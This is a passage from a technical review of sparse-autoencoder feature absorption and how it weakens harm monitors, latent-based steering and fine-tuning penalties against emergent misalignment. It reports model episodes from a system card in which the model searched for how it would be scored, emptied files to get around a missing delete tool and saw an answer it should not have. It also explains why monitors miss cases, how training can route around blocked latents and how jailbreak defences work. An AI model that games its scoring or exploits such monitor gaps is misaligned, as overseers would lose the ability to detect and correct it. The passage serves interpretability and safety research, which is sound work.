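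At least part of the shortfall arose because the SAEs lost some of the information altogether. Absorption alone would leave the reconstruction intact, so a dense probe on the reconstruction should do about as well as one on the original activations. On the shifted prompts, it did worse by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. The probe on the original activations ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 pair in 1,000, while the probe on the reconstruction did so in about 1 in 20 or 25, depending on the SAE.

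The remaining gap is harder to explain. A single latent couldn't fit the training data, but about 20 could. Absorption would produce this result, but so would splitting or a concept made up of simpler ones such as danger and violence. Smith and colleagues think the gap probably has several causes, including latents that don't match the model's concepts cleanly, directions missing from the SAE, and latents for accidental clues. Absorption would be one way for a latent to fail to match its concept.

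If absorption were the main problem, reducing it should improve the classifiers. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) reduced it by replacing random tokens with an ellipsis during training. The table gives the paper's results for Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with absorption scores converted so that lower is better.

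| L0 | Absorption, before and after | Score of classifiers using a few latents, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.2% → 5.4% | 74.5 → 74.2 |
| 40 | 2.6% → 1.2% | 73.3 → 77.3 |

Classification improved clearly alongside the smaller reduction in absorption, but not alongside the larger one. On shifted data, the new training method raised performance by only 2.4% at an L0 of 20, and dense probes still performed better. This suggests absorption was not the main limitation in these tests. But the SAEs had only 4,096 latents, and absorption is worse in wider SAEs.

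Nobody has measured how much of the shortfall in detecting harm with single latents is due to absorption. It could be a large part or almost none.

### Other reasons a harm latent stays silent

A developer who finds that a harm latent misses some harmful prompts needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. The language model may not represent the concept, as seems to have happened with Weng and colleagues' Hindi prompts. Or the SAE may have only a latent for a narrower concept than the label describes, as with "living room" in English. Recent work has identified two other causes, both of which can affect a latent that normally works.

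#### Losing a place at the TopK cutoff

In a TopK SAE, a latent can be inactive because other latents narrowly outrank it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by paraphrasing texts and measuring sensitivity, the probability that a latent active on the original text is also active on the paraphrase.

In SAEs trained on GPT-2 with three values of k and three widths, average sensitivity for rare latents (those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations) fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128. Width made little difference at a given k, although Tian and colleagues had found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider.

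A latent's distance from the cutoff was a good predictor of whether it would stay active after paraphrasing. Of the activations closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One rare latent held the last of the 128 places by a margin of 0.022 and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content.

This complicates the choice of L0, because raising it reduces absorption but also seems to make rare latents less stable, and a harm latent is probably rare in ordinary text. The danger may be smaller than the averages suggest, though. A larger k lets in many weak activations, which are the easiest to displace, and these probably account for part of the decline. A harm latent that fires strongly should be fairly stable. Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's activations over its tokens before testing, so the figures could differ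 for a monitor that checks each token separately.

#### Changes in context or formatting

Adding irrelevant text to a request or changing its format can also change which latents fire. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, made such changes to 1,000 prompts and looked for latents that responded in a consistent direction. In all 27 SAEs they tested, added context and format wrappers had larger effects than small edits to words or punctuation.

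They then tested whether this matters for detecting harm, using 1,800 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers. They trained linear classifiers on the SAE latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only unmodified prompts, then applied the fixed classifiers to modified versions of the test prompts. AUC stayed above 0.90 under every type of modification, but 4.2% to 9.5% of the decisions flipped even though the underlying request was the same.

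A few latents caused most of these errors. When Mei and Ma chose about 20 latents per prompt and gave the classifier those latents' values from the unmodified prompt, about 72% of the errors disappeared. They did not test whether absorption contributed, but it could if, for example, a role-play wrapper activated a latent that had absorbed part of the harm direction.

Such failures are hard to predict from a latent's label. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, the latents that stopped activating after a small addition to the prompt had only slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed active.

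#### Telling the causes apart

| Cause of the silence | Does a dense probe detect the harm? | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Yes | The latent misses prompts on which a particular narrower latent fires |
| The model doesn't represent the concept | No | The latent misses a whole language or topic |
| The SAE has only a narrower latent | Yes | The latent misses everything outside the narrower concept |
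| TopK cutoff | Yes | The latent fires on some wordings of a request and narrowly misses the cutoff on others |
| Context or formatting | Usually | The latent fires on a request in one format and not in another |

For a TopK SAE, recording the latent's score before the selection step helps distinguish absorption from exclusion by higher-scoring latents. An excluded latent will have a positive score just below the cutoff. In Chanin and Wilken-Smith's proof, a fully absorbed latent has a score of zero, so it would not activate even without the selection step.

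### How to test a harm latent for absorption

The tests that researchers developed for spelling suggest a procedure for harm:

1. **Measure recall for each type of harm.** Use the threshold that the monitor will use, and include several formats and languages. Missing five out of five prompts in a category is already strong evidence against 90% recall, but the true figure could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Missing 60 out of 60 would put it below 5%.
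2. **Apply a dense probe to the missed prompts.** Train it on labelled prompts from every type of harm and test it on prompts it has not seen. If it detects harm where the latent is silent, the activation contained the information.
3. **Look for latents that carry the harm direction.** On those prompts, calculate how much each active latent contributes along the probe's direction, as SAEBench does for spelling. Repeat the search with random directions to see how many matches arise by chance.
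4. **Check whether the model uses that contribution.** Set the suspected latent to zero and see whether the model becomes less likely to refuse the request or to call it harmful. As with the "short" latent, a second ablation that spares the harm direction can confirm that the model was relying on it.

For the third step, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives thresholds that it applies to families of concepts as well as to spelling. It counts full absorption when all the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction. That latent's decoder must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe. The 40% threshold would miss cases in which the component along the harm direction is split among many latents, so it would be sensible to report their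 combined contribution too.

The categories in the first step may not match the absorbing latents. If a latent for arsenic has absorbed the harm direction, recall for poisoning as a whole might fall only slightly. Developers can look for such gaps by grouping all missed prompts according to the narrower latents that fire on them.

A dense probe can also miss harmful prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors that detect harm from a model's hidden activations with the model's own refusals, at the same rate of false alarms. Monitors that used the activation at the end of the user's instruction caught 22% to 29% of the harmful cases, 3 to 11 percentage points fewer than the refusals caught. This is far below the near-perfect result in the DeepMind study, so how well such monitors work depends on the test. People, rather than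 the probe, should therefore label which prompts are harmful.

A latent that fails the fourth step, the causal check, can still serve as an alarm if it reliably fires on harmful requests, even if the model doesn't use it. The check matters more for deciding whether to call the failure absorption in Chanin and Wilken-Smith's original sense.

### Recovering the missed cases

Once developers know which latent has absorbed part of the harm direction, they can try to add the missing part back. In Chanin and Wilken-Smith's proof, this works perfectly. Let z₁ and z₂ be the activations of the parent and child latents. When both features are present, z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1, so

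$$z_1 + \delta z_2 = (1-\delta) + \delta = 1$$

The sum is also 1 when the parent appears alone, and 0 when neither feature is present. Projecting the reconstruction onto the parent direction gives the same number, because the child latent's decoder direction contains δ of the parent:

$$f_1\cdot\hat{a} = z_1\,(f_1\cdot f_1) + z_2\,f_1\cdot(f_2 + \delta f_1) = z_1 + \delta z_2$$

It also works on the trained toy SAE in which the parent's strength varied. There δ was about 0.78 and the decoder columns had length one, so the correct weight for the child latent is 0.78/√(1 + 0.78²), or about 0.615.

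| True strength of parent | Child present? | Parent latent alone | Parent latent + 0.615 × child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | Yes | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 0 | 0.77 |

An alarm with a threshold of 0.6 would miss the last three cases if it used only the parent latent, but would catch all of them if it used the combined reading.

Monitoring can fail on exceptions to the hierarchy, where the child feature is present without the parent. Suppose the child feature is the topic of poison and the text is harmless first-aid advice. In the proof's SAE, the parent latent does not fire and the child latent fires at 1, so the combined reading is δ although the true value is 0. If absorption is complete, a harmful request about poisoning and the first-aid advice activate the same latent at the same strength, so no rule that uses only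 these two latents can tell them apart. The original activation still distinguishes them, since its projection onto the parent direction is 1 for the request and 0 for the advice.

In a real SAE, many latents may carry part of the harm direction, so the natural reading is a sum over all of them:

$$\sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot p)$$

Here dᵢ is a latent's decoder direction and p is the harm direction. A dense probe can supply p, and so can the broad latent's own decoder direction, which requires no labels and, in the proof, stays correct however much absorption there is. But anyone who has p can apply it directly to the model's activation and avoid the SAE's information loss. The main benefit of using the SAE is that it breaks the score down by latent, so a reviewer can see whether an alarm came from "poison" or "fraud".

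That benefit shrinks as the number of latents grows. Smith and colleagues needed about 20 latents to fit their training data, and those still generalised worse than a dense probe. Mei and Ma's two classifiers used 415 and 862 latents, too many to check by hand for gaps. Individual errors may still have short explanations, since about 20 latents accounted for most of the errors that formatting caused.

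### How Anthropic uses SAE latents for monitoring

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how one developer uses such latents. In February, Anthropic listed SAE features among its tools for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers analyses of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, and covers safeguards against misuse separately.

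The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic used SAE latents to search transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning for signs of trouble. Staff listed concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). They found latents for each concept by comparing texts that contained it with similar texts that did not.

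They flagged a transcript if any latent's highest activation in it was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The pipeline removed groups in which a latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

In one episode, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing fired as it considered this workaround.

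Anthropic's description of the method gives no figure for recall. The top-1% threshold controls how many ordinary transcripts the pipeline flags, but the share of bad transcripts it flags is unknown. Measuring that share would require transcripts already known to contain the behaviour, perhaps ones that staff had planted.

Absorption matters less for Anthropic's use of latents than for a monitor that relies on one broad harm latent. Anthropic used latents for many concepts, so a case that one latent misses may activate another. It also used them to find cases worth reading, so a miss meant one fewer case to read, whereas a miss in a safety check could let a harmful request through.

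The danger is greater when people treat inactive latents as evidence that nothing is wrong. In one episode, Mythos Preview wrote a database query that was too broad, and the results included an answer that it was not supposed to see. No concerning latents were active as it wrote the query, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the access was accidental. This interpretation is more plausible because latents for cheating fired strongly once the answer appeared, which shows that they work in this setting. But a latent that fires when the model sees a forbidden answer may not fire when the model is planning to look for one. Only a test of the latent's recall on known cases of such planning would show whether it does.

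## What absorption does to edits of a broad harm latent

Developers can also use a harm latent to change what a model does, by setting the latent to zero, fixing it at a chosen value, or adding its decoder direction to the model's activations. Because of absorption, an edit that works through the latent's activation goes wrong on inputs where the latent should fire but doesn't. Using only the decoder direction avoids this problem because the edit doesn't depend on whether the latent fires.

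### Each edit in the two-feature model

In the SAE from Chanin and Wilken-Smith's proof, let f₁ be the harm direction and f₂ the poison direction, and suppose fraud has no latent of its own. A fraud request has the activation f₁, and a poisoning request has f₁ + f₂. As before, the harm latent fires at 1 on the fraud request and at 1 − δ on the poisoning request, where the poison latent adds the missing δf₁ along with f₂.

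The table shows the activation that each edit passes on to the rest of the model.

| Edit | Harmless text | Fraud request | Poisoning request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | f₁ | f₁ + f₂ |
| Set the harm latent to zero | 0 | 0 | δf₁ + f₂ |
| Multiply the harm latent by s | 0 | sf₁ | (s + δ − sδ)f₁ + f₂ |
| Fix the harm latent at c | cf₁ | cf₁ | (c + δ)f₁ + f₂ |
| Add α times the harm latent's decoder direction | αf₁ | (1 + α)f₁ | (1 + α)f₁ + f₂ |
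| Project f₁ out of the activation | 0 | 0 | f₂ |
| Set both latents to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the harm latent to zero removes the harm direction from the fraud request but leaves δ of it in the poisoning request. Under full absorption, the latent is already zero on the poisoning request, so the edit changes nothing there. In the earlier example, where a fifth of harmful inputs were about poisoning, the edit would remove the harm direction from 80% of harmful inputs and so look mostly successful on average.

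Multiplying the latent fails in the same way. Doubling it raises the represented harm from 1 to 2 on the fraud request but leaves it at 1 on the poisoning request under full absorption. A developer might want to double the latent because recognising harm can help a model refuse. The broad harm latent in Claude 3 Sonnet contributed to a refusal, so turning such a latent down could make a model less safe.

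Fixing the latent at a set value can even increase the harm it was meant to reduce. Suppose a developer fixes it at 0.5 to halve the harm in every request. Harm falls from 1 to 0.5 on the fraud request, but under full absorption it rises from 1 to 1.5 on the poisoning request, because the poison latent still adds 1. The result never exceeds the set value by more than δ, so the excess matters less at high settings. With the latent fixed at 10, for example, the poisoning request ends up at 11.

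Steering, which adds a multiple of the decoder direction, shifts both requests by the same amount whatever δ is, but it also shifts harmless text. Subtracting f₁ everywhere leaves harmless text at −f₁, which may be unlike anything in the model's training. Steering only when the harm latent exceeds a threshold would avoid changing harmless text, but under full absorption it would never switch on for poisoning, so the original problem would return.

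Projection subtracts exactly as much of the harm direction as the activation contains:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot f_1)\,f_1$$

This removes harm from both requests, keeps the topic of poison and leaves harmless text alone. It doesn't depend on δ, because it uses the SAE only to get the direction f₁.

Both steering and projection need the decoder direction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions that encoder directions may not represent features cleanly, as absorption illustrates. At δ = 1, the harm latent's encoder direction is f₁ − f₂, which is at right angles to the poisoning request, f₁ + f₂. Projecting out this direction would leave the poisoning request unchanged and turn the fraud request, f₁, into ½f₁ + ½f₂, adding a poison component to a request unrelated to poison.

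Setting both latents to zero removes the harm signal from this layer's representation of a poisoning request, but it also removes the topic. The same edit would remove the topic from harmless first-aid advice about poison.

Developers can also test for absorption by comparing edits. If zeroing the harm latent has little effect on poisoning requests, but projecting out its decoder direction has a large one, other latents or the SAE's reconstruction error must contain the harm direction. If zeroing the "poison" latent then removes most of what remains of that direction, absorption is the likely explanation.

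Something similar holds for averages over many inputs in a real model. Let z be a latent's activation, and let g be the rate at which some output changes as the activation moves along the latent's decoder direction. For small edits, steering by α changes the output by αE[g] on average, where E is the average over inputs. Zeroing the latent changes it by about

$$-E[z\,g] = -\big(E[z]\,E[g] + \mathrm{Cov}(z,g)\big)$$

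*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that the covariance can have either sign and can outweigh the other term when a latent fires rarely. A latent may therefore seem unimportant when researchers zero it and powerful when they steer with it. Absorption can cause this, but the formula requires only that the latent fires on the wrong inputs for the output being studied.

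### What the two-feature model leaves out

The model assumes that the harm and poison directions are at right angles, which is unlikely. If their dot product is ρ, projecting f₁ out of the poisoning request leaves f₂ − ρf₁, whose length is √(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.5, the poison direction loses about 13% of its length, both in the poisoning request and in harmless first-aid advice. Steering by subtracting f₁ also lowers the reading along f₂ by ρ. The overlap between the two directions, rather than absorption, makes projection less precise than the table suggests.

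The model also has no reconstruction error. When researchers edit latents, they often add back the part of the activation that the SAE didn't reconstruct, so that the SAE's errors don't change the output. Chanin and Wilken-Smith did this in their spelling tests. If some of the harm direction is in that part, zeroing latents can't remove it, even if the developer finds every latent that carries harm. This is a realistic worry because Google DeepMind's SAEs lost some information about harmful intent. Projection acts on the whole activation, so it would remove the harm direction from that part too.

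A bigger omission is the rest of the language model. An edit changes one layer, and later layers may rebuild the concept from what remains. If "poison" and "my colleague" are both still present, a later layer could again represent the request as harmful. Attention may also have copied the information to another token before the edit, as it did with first letters by about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) found that brief edits to a single layer changed the firing patterns of later layers in structured ways.

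Finally, the same vector may have different effects in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a latent can contribute coherently to a model's output without pushing it in one fixed direction across contexts. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found latents in Gemma 3 4B that made the model drop a role-play character and speak as an assistant. Once the character had replied, three of these latents still worked, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user turn. Steering that looks uniform in the table may therefore work on some harmful requests and not on others, for reasons unrelated to absorption.

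### Latents that can write a concept but not detect it

In the two-feature model, a fully absorbed harm latent can write harm into a poisoning request but can't detect it there. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026), an audit of trained SAEs, found the same combination, though from a different cause. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into eight numbers, and the network represented 22 of them and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one and a deliberately poor one, and matched each feature to the latent with the closest decoder direction.

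For each match, Bal tested reading by presenting the feature alone, setting the latent to zero and checking whether the feature disappeared from the network's output. Bal tested writing by leaving the feature out, forcing the latent on and checking whether the feature appeared. The score in both tests was the change in the target feature divided by the average change in the other features.

In five cases, two of them in the good SAE, the latent never fired when its matched feature was present, so zeroing it had no effect. But steering with the same latents gave scores of 143 to 310, among the highest in the audit. Their decoder directions were almost perfectly aligned with the matched features, with cosine similarities above 0.98 in absolute value. Bal reports no latent that passed the reading test but failed the writing test.

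The cause was superposition. The network had stored pairs of features at opposite ends of one direction, and the SAE learned one latent for each such direction. Because a latent's activation can't be negative, it fired only for the feature at the positive end. Steering still worked because Bal could push the latent below zero.

Bal did not test for absorption, and calls the problem absorption's "hierarchy-free sibling". The two differ in practice because a latent with an absorbed child still fires on the rest of its concept. If a narrower latent had absorbed poisoning, for example, a harm latent would pass a reading test on fraud and fail one on poisoning, so the result would depend on which examples the researcher picked.

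Bal also ran the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even with a much lower similarity threshold, and one of those latents never fired on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate. Still, Bal's advice to test a latent for reading before monitoring with it, and for writing before steering with it, seems right.

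*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output, and argues that earlier studies got poor steering results because they chose the wrong latents. A label such as "harmful request" describes the inputs that activate a latent, so it is weak evidence about what steering with that latent will do.

### The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o

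The best-known example of a single latent with broad effects on harmful behaviour comes from OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment. This happens when a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied it in GPT-4o using an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

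They compared latent activations on 44 prompts before and after training on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most. They then steered with each latent by adding its decoder direction at every token. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and chose the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The most effective latent was called "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice. It was also active in every emergently misaligned model examined. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that steering individual latents could similarly increase or reduce misalignment in four open-weight models.

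This shows that a single broad latent can be powerful for editing, but such latents could still be affected by absorption. Wang and colleagues don't appear to have tested for it, and steering can't detect it, just as it can't in the moral-foundation latents.

Wang and colleagues used the latent's average activation to tell misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes from a single prompt. These results are less informative about absorption than they might seem, because an average can separate two models even if the latent misses many individual answers. Someone checking each answer would need to know the latent's recall.

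Absorption could still have affected which latents they found. They steered only with latents whose activation rose on the 44 prompts. If specific latents had absorbed a general "malice" latent on those prompts, its activation might not have risen, in which case they would not have tried steering with it. It is also unclear why ten latents passed the test. Absorption or splitting could explain this, or the model may have several kinds of bad character.

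### Blocking latents during fine-tuning

Steering changes a finished model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to stop emergent misalignment from developing in the first place. They chose 20 latents in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a procedure similar to Wang and colleagues'. Each latent had to cause misalignment when they steered the original model one way, and reduce it when they steered a misaligned model the other way. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, with an added penalty. For latents that rise in misaligned models, the penalty is

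$$\lambda \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; z_k^{\text{new}} - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

where z is the latent's activation on the training responses. Latents that fall in misaligned models get the mirror image. The aim was for the model to learn the bad financial advice without becoming malicious in general.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned, versus none for the original model. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. A very strong one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the bad advice came from other fields. At one setting, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six fields. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model did about 4% worse at the task it was meant to learn.

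The choice of latents mattered. Penalising 20 random latents had no effect on misalignment, and penalising the 20 whose activation changed most only partly reduced it. Penalising more of the selected latents lowered misalignment, with a marked drop at about 13. The three latents added just before that drop had only a weak effect by themselves, which suggests the reduction depends on blocking enough latents together.

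#### How misalignment came back

With longer training, misalignment returned, even under strong penalties. After two passes through the data, one model was misaligned on about 32% of test prompts, although the penalty term had stayed near zero. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- The latents might have changed their meaning during training. They think this is unlikely, partly because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well.
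- Layers after the penalised one might have learned to produce misalignment by themselves. But it returned even when the researchers froze those layers.
- The model might have found other directions in the same layer. When they replaced layer 20's activations on each generated token with the original model's, misalignment disappeared. A new search also turned up other latents in that layer that could control misalignment, with about 60% of the steering power of the original set.

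The evidence favours other directions in the same layer, since penalising a larger set of 100 latents, including some found in the relapsed model, kept misalignment consistently lower during long training.

They did not test whether absorption helped the model get around the penalty, but the two-feature model shows how it could. The penalty acts on the harm latent's activation, which depends on the encoder direction f₁ − δf₂. The poison latent writes f₂ + δf₁. The dot product of the two is

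$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_2 + \delta f_1) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

Fine-tuning can therefore push activations along the poison latent's decoder direction, which adds δ units of harm for every unit of poison. This does not activate the harm latent any further, so the penalty stays at zero while harm increases. Without absorption, the same direction would contain no harm. Penalising the poison latent as well would stop fine-tuning from adding harm this way, just as the larger set of latents helped in the experiment.

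An equally good explanation, which requires no absorption, is that the model has several separate directions for misalignment and the first 20 latents covered only some of them. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by projecting the relapsed model's activations onto the blocked latents' decoder directions. If those projections had risen while the latents' activations hadn't, other latents would be carrying the blocked directions, as absorption predicts.

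Making this measurement on the test prompts would be important because the penalty covers only the training responses. Its low value doesn't show that the blocked latents stayed inactive when the model gave malicious answers to other questions.

### Steering with many latents at once

A defence called CC-Delta avoids relying on any one latent or its label. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues designed it to make models refuse harmful requests even when they are wrapped in a jailbreak (*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, 2026). They took 2,020 pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmful request and a jailbreak containing it word for word. They measured how much each latent's activation differed on the words the two prompts share, and used a statistical test to pick out the latents that differed consistently. The defence shifts those latents back towards their values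 on the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse.

Although this sounds like an edit that depends on latents firing, it isn't. The defence adds a fixed amount Δᵢ to each selected latent, decodes the result and adds back the SAE's reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant, everything else cancels out:

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

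Here S is the set of selected latents, dᵢ is a latent's decoder direction and α is the strength. Every token gets the same vector, regardless of which latents are active. A developer can therefore compute it once and no longer need the SAE.

Assogba and colleagues tested the defence, CC-Delta, on four models and thirteen kinds of jailbreak, eight of which they had not used to build it. They compared it with the standard steering method, which uses the average difference between activations and no SAE. For a given gain in safety, CC-Delta did less damage to the models' usefulness. It better preserved general knowledge, fluency and instruction following in 11 of 12 comparisons, and was equal in the other. Its main drawback was that models followed instructions less well as the defence got stronger.

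Effective protection often took tens to hundreds of latents. Assogba and colleagues suggest that some earlier attempts at steering with SAEs failed because researchers used only a handful of latents and trusted their labels too much. If absorption had spread a general direction across many latents, we would expect protection to require many of them. But splitting would have the same effect, and so would a jailbreak that changes many unrelated things about how a model represents a request. The study's main experiments don't test for absorption.

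Absorption could still affect how CC-Delta chooses its latents, since a latent that doesn't fire on either prompt shows no difference. Suppose a jailbreak halves the harm direction in every request. On a fraud request, the harm latent drops from 1 to 0.5, so the test can detect it. On a poisoning request under full absorption, the harm latent is zero with or without the jailbreak. The poison latent stays at 1, because its encoder responds only to poison. Neither latent changes, so the jailbreak's effect ends up entirely in the reconstruction error.

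The defence can still protect against poisoning requests. It learns the harm latent's direction from the fraud requests and then adds that direction to every prompt, including those on which the latent never fires. If a fifth of the training requests were about poisoning, the average shift would be 0.4 instead of 0.5, and a slightly larger α would compensate. But if specific latents had absorbed almost every kind of harm, few training requests would show any change in the harm latent, and the statistical test might not select it.

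## Training methods meant to keep general latents firing

A standard SAE's loss scores only the combined output of all its latents, so it does not penalise a general latent for failing to fire when specific latents make up for it. Several newer methods try to prevent this. Some also score the output of the general latents without the specific ones, and others let a specific latent fire only when its general latent does. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from spelling tasks.

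### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-tested method is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several SAEs of increasing size inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation by themselves. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

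$$\sum_{m \in M} \left( \|a - \hat{a}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

Here M is the set of sizes, â_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and S_m is the sparsity penalty on those latents. BatchTopK versions leave out the penalty. A small term, omitted here, revives latents that have stopped firing. After training, people use all the latents together, as with any other SAE.

The two-feature model from Chanin and Wilken-Smith's proof shows why this discourages gaps. Let the smallest SAE contain only the harm latent, and let the full SAE contain the harm and poison latents. On a poisoning request, f₁ + f₂, the harm latent alone reconstructs (1 − δ)f₁. The squared error at the inner level is therefore 1 + δ². The 1 is unavoidable, since the poison latent is not available there, but the δ² is a new cost of absorption. Absorption still lowers the L1 penalty, by λδ at each of the two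 levels, so the part of the loss that depends on δ is

$$\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta$$

This is lowest at δ = λ. With λ = 0.035, the value that matched the earlier toy result, the harm latent fires at 0.965 on poisoning requests, whereas in a standard SAE it would not fire on them.

The protection depends on where the latents are in the order. If the harm and poison latents are both among the first 2,048, they appear together at every level, and the loss rewards absorption as before. Experiments with different sets of sizes are consistent with this. Bussmann and colleagues found more absorption with three levels, the smallest containing 8,192 latents, than with five. Ten levels, starting at 384 latents, reduced absorption slightly more than five did but made the reconstructions and the automated interpretability scores much worse.

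### Results on toy data and on Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. In a standard SAE with 20 latents, the parent latents did not fire whenever one of their child latents fired, but in a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, they still did.

They found the same contrast in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its general latent for female words still fired on both.

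On Gemma 2 2B, they compared Matryoshka SAEs with standard BatchTopK SAEs, using the first-letter test. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of main latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

A tenfold reduction in absorption for two percentage points of variance is a good trade for most purposes. Training took about 50% longer.

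Setting latents to zero also removed concepts more effectively in Matryoshka SAEs. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on biographies in which profession and gender always went together, then zeroed the latents for gender and checked whether the classifier got better at telling professions apart. In another, they zeroed the latents for one class and checked whether a probe for that class got worse while the probes for other classes did not. Both tests are relevant to absorption because zeroing removes a concept completely only if the chosen latents contain all of it.

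Karvonen and colleagues confirmed the advantage in SAEBench, which compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other types. At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and both removal tests. On absorption and the gender test, they led by 30% to 40%. They were also the only type that generally got better at separating concepts as the number of latents grew. Above an L0 of 200, however, they were often no better than other types, and their advantage on the gender test did not appear in the much smaller model Pythia-160M.

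SAEBench has one test that directly concerns dangerous content. The test finds latents that fire on text about hazardous biology but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to a negative value whenever they fire. With a good SAE, this edit should make the model fail questions about dangerous biology while it still answers other questions correctly. Absorption could matter because the edit does nothing on text where the selected latents don't fire.

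Yet this test is not among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs scored best, and ReLU SAEs, which had the worst absorption scores, did about as well as other types. One likely reason is that the test selects many latents at once, so narrow latents can make up for a broad one that fails to fire. The test also covers only one kind of harm, because Gemma 2 2B lacked the knowledge needed for most of the other available question sets.

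### How closing the gaps can cause false alarms

The harm latent can also reduce the inner level's error by including part of the poison direction, a possibility the two-feature calculation left out. This is feature hedging, which Chanin and colleagues found in SAEs too narrow to have a latent for every feature. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they are prone to it.

The amount of hedging in the simplest case can be worked out exactly. Suppose the inner level has one latent, with the same direction l, of length one, for its encoder and decoder. Its squared error on an activation h is ‖h‖² − (h·l)², so the best direction is the one that makes the average of (h·l)² largest. Let q be the share of harmful requests that are about poisoning, and let l point along f₁ + tf₂. The best value of t is

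$$t = \frac{\sqrt{(1-q)^2 + 4q^2} - (1-q)}{2q}$$

At q = 0.2, as in the earlier harm example, t is 0.24, which matches the toy result. At q = 0.5, t rises to 0.62, so the most common kinds of harm distort the latent most.

A harm latent with t = 0.24 would fire at about 0.23 on harmless first-aid advice about poison. That would not set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.6, but activations from several topics can add up. Suppose the latent also includes poison, guns and drugs, each at a quarter of the weight it gives to harm. A detective novel that involves all three but contains no harmful request would then activate it at 0.69 and set off the alarm. The same latent would fire at 0.92 on a fraud request, so a higher threshold could still separate the two, but the margin is much smaller than it should be.

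Harmless text about poison also limits hedging to some extent, because hedging makes the latent fire on that text when it should not, which increases the sparsity penalty. In a toy experiment where the second feature sometimes appeared without the first, Chanin and colleagues found hedging under a weak L1 penalty but none under a strong one.

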